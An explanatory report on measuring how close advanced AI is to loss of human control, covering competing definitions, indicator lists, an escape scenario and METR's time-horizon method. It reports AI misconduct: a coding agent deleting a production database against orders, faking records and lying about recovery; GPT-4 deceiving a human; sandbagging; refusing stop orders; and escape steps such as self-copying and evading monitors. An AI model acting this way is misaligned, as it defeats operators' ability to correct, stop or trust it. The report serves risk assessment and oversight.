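# How to gauge how close advanced AI is to loss of human control: indicators of capability, autonomy and physical integration

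## What loss of control means and why closeness to it is hard to observe

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot reliably correct, stop or reverse what those systems do. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this concern in the first decades of computing. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The subject was long confined to theorists but now appears in legislation. As Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research note, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading developers must identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (systems that handle many kinds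 of task, as chatbots do) requires the companies it covers to assess the risk.

Nobody has seen a full loss of control, and an assessment that waited for one would be too late to be useful. Assessors therefore use indicators, which are observable things whose changes they treat as evidence that loss of control is nearer or further away. What counts as evidence depends on how loss of control is defined, and existing definitions differ more than they first appear to.

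### Four definitions and a deleted database

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Its February 2026 edition describes loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted outcomes (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the research organisation RAND, describes situations where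 human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose an AI system has escaped from the company running it, but a cloud provider can still easily switch it off. Under the IST definition, the company has lost control. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, nobody has, because someone can still easily regain it. The RAND definition has no condition about recovery and depends on whether oversight failed and how bad the consequences could be.

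A real case shows a further difference between the definitions. Stix and colleagues cite an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a newer definition, which counts it as loss of control when people cannot dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Read literally, this definition includes the database case, because the user could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues found the same problem in the European code, which has similar wording, and argued against reading it literally, partly because every concrete loss-of-control scenario they found in the literature was much larger.

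Two assessors using different definitions could read the same log files, and one could report that loss of control has already happened while the other reports that nothing like it has. It helps to define loss of control as people being unable to reliably correct, stop or reverse what the systems do. This definition excludes ordinary malfunctions but still covers a disaster that people eventually contain at great expense.

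### Active and passive forms

In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling monitoring, hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand over decisions to AI systems, often for sensible reasons, until they cannot take them back, without any system undermining their control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a similar distinction between loss of control *of* AI and loss of control *to* AI, and illustrate it with the Soviet Union. Citizens first ceded property and free speech to a party whose promises they liked. Later the system came to run mainly to preserve itself, and none of its participants fully controlled it. The analogy is loose, but it is useful for showing how the passive form can make the active form more likely.

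There is some measured evidence for the passive mechanism. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. It also cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. These are modest effects on single tasks, and a hospital that noticed them could still turn the tool off. But they show how the skill people would need to take a decision back can fade while a machine makes that decision.

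Not every assessment covers both forms. The International AI Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active form, and the Apollo study excludes gradual disempowerment as too uncertain. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and officials in May 2026, covers both and adds another route, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Active loss of control produces events that might show up in a test or a log, but the passive form may produce no event, only a slow change in how many decisions people still make or check. A reassuring conclusion about active loss of control therefore does not rule out the passive form.

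### Degrees of severity and persistence

Loss of control also varies in degree. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They grouped these into three categories by severity (how many people the scenario affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

*Deviation* covers events that cause limited harm and that people can easily contain. Examples include the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without asking its user, who had only wanted it to find the cheapest option.

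*Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, which Stix and colleagues take from earlier work, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

*Strict* loss of control is permanent and total. The main case is human extinction, from a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter followed by a long collapse of agriculture.

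The lower boundary is a sum of money. A US government risk assessment of 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, which is about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues put dollars on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, with 100 at $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

For $1.4 billion, the score is 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74, or about 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Eight scenarios are classed as Bounded, four as Strict and none as Deviation, which is why the term "loss of control" is reserved for the upper two categories, Bounded and Strict.

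The scheme is useful for discussing the size of an incident but less useful for measuring it. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a case where one is high and the other is low, though such cases are possible. An AI system that copied itself across the internet and did almost no damage would be very hard to stop, and for anyone gauging closeness to loss of control it would be among the most alarming incidents on record. The dollar scale would still place it near the database incident.

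### Capability, propensity and the conditions of deployment

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) names three factors that have to come together for a system to worry assessors more than others do. Capability is what a system can do when it tries and is well set up. Propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way when nothing forces it to. The deployment environment covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and its permissions, meaning the actions people allow it to take and the accounts, tools and data they allow it to use.

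Capability, propensity or environment alone is not enough for loss of control. An early version of one leading chatbot produced messages telling a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, but it had almost no capability to act on this bad propensity. A system that can break into computers but does so only when a security team asks has the capability without the propensity. Environment also matters, because an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, regardless of the models they run on.

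A misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it can all be present without loss of control, so an assessor needs to know how much of each would be enough. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) under test at OpenAI broke into parts of another company's systems. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that "all three" factors had come together in a real system. People still stopped the activity, so the factors were present in amounts too small for loss of control.

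Stix and colleagues report that researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities and propensities would be enough for loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. Stix and colleagues therefore propose concentrating on deployment and permissions, which an operator can inspect and change today. This is sensible, but they concede that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access. Permissions would then no longer be independent of capability, because they would depend partly on how well the system can persuade.

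A low propensity score doesn't guarantee safety either. Someone might instruct a system to undermine control, and Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction in a well-aligned system with wide access to critical machinery could also set off a disaster.

### No past cases to calibrate on

A weather service can check its forecasts against what happened. If it gave a 30% chance of a storm on each of a hundred days and storms came on about thirty of them, its forecasts were well calibrated. Sixty storms would indicate a problem with the model. Banks check their forecasts of loan defaults the same way. Past cases also show how reliable a warning sign is, because the forecaster can count how often it preceded the event and how often it was a false alarm.

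For loss of control, the first of those rates is zero divided by zero, because there have been no cases. The second is also uncertain. Many warning signs have appeared without a loss of control following, but some that look like false alarms in 2026 may turn out to have been correct early warnings.

The absence of any loss of control so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If, for illustration, the chance of loss of control were the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through four years without it, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, would be (1 − *p*)⁴. That stays above 5% for every *p* up to about 0.53, so by the usual 95% standard, four such years cannot exclude a yearly chance of one in two. This calculation illustrates how little the record shows and is not an estimate of the risk. It even overstates what the record shows, because it treats the systems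 of 2022 and those of 2026 as the same.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also deal with disasters too rare for them to estimate the risk by counting past cases. Instead, they work it out from failures of individual parts, which they can observe, and from a good understanding of how the parts fit together. AI assessors have laboratory tests and small incidents to work from, but they lack a comparable understanding of how these fit together. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well, and that the evidence could not settle whether present behaviour would scale up to loss of control. Stix and colleagues also describe a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. Without a date for the event, it is difficult to judge even in hindsight which indicators gave good warning.

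Researchers acknowledge that closeness to loss of control is hard to observe. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". The Singapore Consensus describes loss-of-control assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". In December 2026, after that summer's incidents, Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had fallen behind what AI systems can do.

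### What the expert reports judged, and when

Two large expert reports have nonetheless reached conclusions about current systems. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in the relevant areas. It reached this conclusion partly because agents failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress. They also could not reliably get past the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing, a key step in copying themselves. When models tried to deceive testers or evade oversight in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

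That conclusion rests on evidence published before December 2025. The same report estimated that the length of task agents can carry out doubles every seven months. Even without any acceleration, that length would more than triple over the following year, so the first of those reasons would soon stop holding.

In the Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026 and published online in August, Bengio and colleagues also judged current capabilities insufficient to allow a loss of control. This is hardly a second opinion, because their source for that judgment is the International AI Safety Report, published six months earlier. The newer material around it is more worrying, describing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own running and "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. They also state that current tests cannot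 rule out a given harmful capability, so their judgment is an interpretation of the available evidence and well short of proof.

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to give a verdict of this kind. Its brief on the summer's events, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, contains no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control, and the panel warned that stopping those agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report, sat on the steering committee of the second and co-chairs the panel, so agreement among the three should count for less than agreement among unconnected sources. Anyone quoting the February or summer judgement at the end of 2026 should give its date.

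Assessors still have to proceed, and the steps are fairly settled. They define the danger, choose indicators, measure each one and combine the results. Nobody knows the danger level, the point beyond which loss of control becomes a realistic possibility, so people agree on an alarm level some way below where they think the danger level is, and commit to act when measurements reach the alarm level. Assessors then report the result with its date and uncertainty.

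## Choosing the indicators

An assessor could measure many things about AI, from test scores to robot sales, and many of them are rising. To find the ones that bear on loss of control, it helps to start from a concrete scenario, list the conditions it requires, and look for an observable sign of each.

American intelligence analysts drew up lists like this during the Cold War to spot preparations for a missile launch or a troop movement in time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who apply the method to AI, distinguish an *indicator*, which is something to watch for, from an *indication*, which is evidence that it is happening. Writing the list in advance makes it harder for an assessor to pick signs that suit the latest news.

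### Working back from an escape

In one scenario, an AI system keeps running on computers that its operators do not control. To do so, it has to escape from its operators' computers, keep itself running and withstand attempts to stop it.

| Stage | What must be true | What an assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | The system has a reason to leave, or a person wants it to | How often it tries to copy itself or leave a test environment when nobody has asked it to |
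| Begin | Its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can reach an outside computer | Which AI agents can read the weights, and how fast data can leave the network |
| Continue | It can rent or steal computers to run on | Success rate on test versions of identity checks; money earned per day compared with running costs |
| Continue | It can keep itself running without help | Length of the tasks it completes; how often it recovers from a failure |
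| Resist | People do not notice it or cannot trace it | Share of staged escapes that monitoring detects |
| Resist | People cannot remove copies faster than new ones appear | Copying time in tests; time from alert to full shutdown in a drill |

All six conditions have to hold, so good evidence that one of them is absent would be reassuring. But some are easy to get around. If a company has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, and it no longer matters how well the company guards its own copy. A person might also launch the system deliberately, in which case it needs no motive of its own. It is harder for the system to do without computers to run on, so an indicator of its access to them covers more versions of the scenario.

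Putting numbers on a condition often shows which details matter. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying takes about nine days, which gives people far more time to notice. The cap is therefore worth recording, and a network administrator can look it up.

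The last condition compares how fast the model copies itself with how fast defenders remove the copies. Suppose every copy makes one more copy each day, and defenders then remove a share *q* of all copies. Each day the number of copies is multiplied by 2 × (1 − *q*). If defenders remove 40% a day, the factor is 1.2, and after ten days there are about six times as many copies as at the start. If they remove 60%, the factor is 0.8, and about a tenth are left. A test of how fast the model can copy itself is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how fast people can respond.

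These indicators suit this scenario and may miss others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. An assessor who repeated the exercise for gradual loss of control would choose quite different indicators, such as the share of a hospital's decisions that doctors still check, or how long the hospital could operate with its AI switched off.

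### What five published lists include

Most assessors can start from a published list of indicators. IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, which the business school sets using data and expert judgement, tracks three dimensions. Bengio and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of seven capabilities in the International AI Safety Report. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) cites five capabilities that the website AI Risk Explorer (AIRE) identified in 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven behaviours. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures 13 aspects with 29 tasks and combines the results into a single score.

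| List | Entries | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| IMD | Sophistication (reasoning and problem-solving); autonomy (working without human input); execution (acting on the physical world, including infrastructure, social networks and weapons) | Propensity: nothing on whether systems act against their operators |
| Bengio and colleagues | Agentic capabilities (planning and acting alone); deception; theory of mind (inferring what people believe and intend); situational awareness (using information about itself and its setting, such as being under test); oversight evasion; persuasion; autonomous replication and adaptation | Physical integration; cyberattack; AI research. The report discusses propensity and deployment separately |
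| AIRE, cited by Azarm and colleagues | Agency; deception; situational awareness; autonomous replication and adaptation; AI research and development | Physical integration; persuasion; cyberattack. AIRE lists five propensities separately, including power-seeking |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Scheming; manipulation; deception; self-preservation; unauthorised resource acquisition; goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations); model and behaviour drift | How capable the system is; physical integration |
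| Huang and colleagues | Motive: curiosity (exploring beyond the task), self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy. Capability: autonomy, cyber capability, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Monitoring evasion: situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding ability), deception, persuasion, sabotage | Physical integration; no separate entries for self-replication or AI research |

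The largest gap is in physical integration, since only IMD tracks how far AI reaches into machines and infrastructure. But IMD has no entry for propensity, so a million warehouse robots would look the same on its three dimensions whether or not they obeyed instructions. A model would get the same score on Huang and colleagues' 13 aspects in a chat window as in the control room of a power station. An assessor who wants to measure both propensity and physical integration has to combine the two lists.

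Huang and colleagues checked their list against simulated failures. Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, they built each scenario from aspects already on the list, one from each of its three groups, so the check can show that the listed aspects matter but can't reveal a missing one.

Another way to check a list of indicators is to compare it with the escape scenario. Self-replication is central to that scenario, but Huang and colleagues do not list it separately. They do list sycophancy, the habit of seeking approval even when doing so sacrifices truth or safety, which matches none of the six conditions. Sycophancy may matter more for passive loss of control, where people could come to rely on a system that keeps agreeing with them.

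Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' list has no measure of ability, so a fairly weak system can trigger its indicators. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. The model clearly deceived the worker, but it had little chance of escaping human control.

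The indicators on that list also overlap. The coding assistant that wiped the database created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming. One incident can therefore count towards three of the seven indicators, and three indicators in a single case is one of the signs of their second-highest warning level.

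IMD takes regulation into account, but none of the five lists includes how quickly people could find and stop a system.

### Five tests and three candidates

A good indicator changes before the harm occurs, and an assessor can measure it the same way each time, so that results can be compared over time. Neither the AI system nor the company that runs it can easily manipulate the result. The indicator also adds information that the other indicators don't provide. For example, if scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of models, one accounts for 81% of the variance in the other (0.9²), so counting both mostly counts the same thing twice. Finally, someone has the power to act when the indicator changes.

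One indicator is a model's success rate at the steps of copying itself, which testers can measure repeatedly in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. This rate should rise early, since a model will probably manage the steps in a sandbox before it manages them outside. If it rises, developers can guard the model's weights better, and cloud companies can tighten their identity checks.

Assessors should report each step of a task separately, along with the number of attempts allowed, because an average can obscure a step that the model usually fails. Bengio and colleagues show results from the UK AI Security Institute for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on other tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on each of four steps and 10% of the time on a fifth. Its average is 78%, but its chance of completing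 all five with one attempt at each is only 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 8%. If it can make 20 attempts at the hard step without anyone noticing, its chance of passing that step rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. These calculations assume that steps and attempts are independent, which real ones may not be.

The success rate does worse on the two remaining tests. It probably rises with general coding ability, so it partly duplicates that measure. A model can also lower its own success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models scored below their usual level when testers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

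Another possible indicator is how often a model refuses an order to stop. Azarm and colleagues had seven models administer a sandboxed Linux computer and sent them a security alert with an order to abandon their task. The alert included a code from the models' opening instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts.

This measure is early and easy to repeat, and it doesn't duplicate the power-seeking test, on which both models had rates below 2%. But it's less clear what it measures. Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning described the alert as an impostor's attempt to trick it, because the alert arrived as a user message rather than a system message. The testers couldn't send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Some of these refusals may therefore show sensible caution about impostors, which operators would want in other circumstances.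 Developers could respond by building a stop channel that the model can verify, and repeating the test over that channel would be more informative. A model that recognised the test could still game it by obeying.

The third candidate is a count of the AI agents that can open cloud accounts or start new servers without a person's approval. The count rises as soon as an operator grants the permission, possibly long before any harm. An operator can update it every week from its own records and reverse a rise by withdrawing permissions. The count also provides information that tests of the model don't. Its main weakness is that a company could game it by requiring a person's approval on paper while its staff approve every request without reading it. An outside assessor would have to trust the company's figures or audit them. The count also measures only how many agents have the opportunity to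 misuse this access, and it may be that none ever do.

### Looking at people and machines together

The first two candidates concern the model, but safety engineers often study the whole system around a machine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of these engineers' methods to AI. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when control fails and a system leaves its safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding out how that could happen.

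The procedure treats the system as a loop. A controller, here a human operator, sends commands through an actuator, such as an emergency switch, to the controlled process, which contains an AI. Sensors send information back to the operator. The operator chooses commands based on a mental model of how the process works, and that model may be wrong.

An analyst first names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws the loop, lists the ways each command could be unsafe, and works out why each might happen. A command can be missing when people need it, given when they don't, badly timed, or in force for the wrong length of time. For example, operators might never give the command to shut down an escaping AI system, or they might give it after a false alarm and cut off a service that hospitals rely on. They might also give it too late, after the system has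 copied itself, or restore the network before they have removed every copy.

Many of the causes that Barrett and colleagues describe lie with people and organisations. Operators may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because revenue or a vital service depends on it. They may have relaxed a safety rule after a period in which they avoided accidents only by luck. They may also underestimate the system's capabilities or react to it too slowly.

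With this approach, an assessor can also measure how often stop orders work without first settling why some fail. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system avoids a command by claiming that its controller is an impostor. Claude Opus 4.6 may have refused the stop orders out of honest caution, but operators still need to know that the orders didn't stop it.

Other indicators that follow from the same analysis include the time from alert to shutdown in a drill, the share of critical services that have a tested way of running without AI, and the number of safety rules that managers have relaxed without a review. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to catch weaknesses that build up while nothing is going wrong, and they count a lack of audits as a weak warning signal too.

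So far, the method is better at suggesting indicators than at measuring them. Barrett and colleagues worked through one simple loop, with human operators and a system already in use, using the example of a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to flag bomb threats in chats. They did not cover groups of interacting AI agents, systems that modify themselves or people who deliberately undermine controls. They also did not compare STPA with other methods, and they know of no method guaranteed to find every hazard. They leave open whether STPA would work for AI systems much more capable than their operators.

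### No agreement on the necessary capabilities

The published lists differ partly because experts disagree about which capabilities are necessary. Stix and colleagues compared the European code of practice with the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Both documents include deception, self-replication, AI research and situational awareness. The report also lists persuasion, theory of mind and cyberattack, among others, while the code adds tendencies such as power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

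Autonomous replication and adaptation is on two of the five lists above, but researchers dispute whether a system would have to copy itself to pose that kind of risk. A single instance that kept running on stolen hardware might be dangerous enough.

Companies also set their critical levels differently. When Stix and colleagues wrote in late 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's would be met once AI had substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Thresholds like these also don't usually cover combinations, such as moderate skill at deception together with high autonomy.

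An assessor can proceed while experts still dispute whether a capability is necessary, by measuring that capability separately and working out the overall result with and without it. The dispute matters to that assessment only if the conclusion changes, in which case the assessor should tell the reader which assumption it depends on.

The assessor can also check which tools, accounts and permissions the system has. For each one, Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether the task needs it, what else the system could do with it, and how tightly the operator can restrict it. They regard critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, but the system's job matters too. An AI system that transcribes archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps to select targets. Because jobs and permissions change, Stix and colleagues advise repeating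 these checks at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

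## Measuring capability

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI system will have a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025).

An ordinary test score is hard to connect to loss of control. If a model answers 85% of exam questions correctly, an assessor can't tell from that whether it could keep a rented server running for a week. A capability measure expressed as a length of time is easier to compare with the steps of an escape, though the comparison can mislead in several ways.

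### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a clear success criterion that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, describes the steps that follow.

Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, make timed attempts at the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task (√(2 × 8)), while the ordinary average would be five hours. Some tasks have no usable human times, and for those METR relies mainly on an expert's estimate. This applied to 29% of the 228 tasks it used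 for most of 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

An AI agent then makes about six separate attempts at each task. METR's staff check for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. In a convenient form,

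ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *s* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is the slope, meaning how much the left-hand side (the log-odds) changes each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the *h* and *s* that make each system's actual successes and failures as likely as possible. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

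Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. A task with that chance of success therefore has to be 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours, which is 16 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

| Human time | Distance from the 50% horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
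| 1 hour | 4 doublings shorter | 2.4 | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 2.3 doublings shorter | 1.4 | 80% |
| 16 hours | none | 0 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 2 doublings longer | −1.2 | 23% |

Anyone repeating this calculation should check the units of the slope. The 0.6 here is for base-2 logarithms, but METR's formula uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope is 0.6 ÷ 0.693, or 0.87. Putting 0.6 into that formula would give an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours, half the correct figure.

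A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, based on how long it takes people, though it is often misread as how long the system can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A set of a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

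### Which success rate matters for an escape

The 50% horizon is a convenient summary, but a real escape attempt might need a much lower or much higher success rate. One success in ten may be enough if a system can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, but even 80% is poor if a single failure would expose it.

Repeated attempts also help less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 50% chance on every attempt, a system would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). But METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed tasks is 50% per try, it would succeed at least once in six tries at a randomly chosen task about 66% of the time. Nguyen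 and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Staying in operation after an escape requires a high success rate on short tasks. Suppose a system has to complete a one-hour repair every day, and any failure shuts it down. At the 92% success rate in the table above, its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.92³⁰, or about 8%. At a 99% success rate, it is 74%. A system that could recover from its own mistakes would do better.

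METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon is a weak check on the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, one of which is the 50% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges that improving on the hardest tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon.

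### How the tasks became too easy

A time horizon is reliable only while the system still fails enough of the test's tasks. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. No task was longer than 30 hours.

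Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the width of that interval to the test being nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems solved most of its hardest tasks. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so that end of the estimate depends on extending a curve beyond the data.

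On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Progress can appear to stop when a test is saturated, because the test can no longer measure it. An assessor should then report the result as a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours on the tasks of May 2026". The highest point on the chart also may not belong to the most capable system, because METR has limited staff time and has at times had no horizon for prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

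### The update of November 2026

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. In the accompanying post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that testers find those skills increasingly difficult to measure. The new measurements include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

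OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can finish, called their time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from the news site The Information, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). "About a working week" is a journalist's rounding, so a formal assessment should take the exact horizon and its confidence interval from METR's data.

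Even people close to the work had expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or roughly a working week.

The doubling time depends heavily on which years and tasks go into it. METR's January figures and the reported November one imply very different yearly growth:

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
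|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, January 2026 tasks with older results for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| As reported for the November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last column is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 2^(12 ÷ 3.6), or about 10.

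A different set of tasks can change the results even when the AI systems stay the same. When METR switched to the larger set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used slightly different selections of models. A horizon from November is directly comparable with one from the spring only if both come from the same tasks.

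The results on judgement were much weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap may come from how models are trained. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much less well when success is hard to define or takes months to become clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics,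 and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up.

But if none of a model's designs is useful, it scores zero whether it nearly succeeded or came nowhere close, just as a saturated test can't distinguish two very strong models. A finer scale, such as how many hours a researcher would need to make each design usable, would show improvement earlier.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

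In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its results depend on its own choices. It had recently corrected a fitting error that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter, and it used the note to look for other weaknesses.

A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. In one experiment, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. In the real results, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which stretched it out at the long end. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

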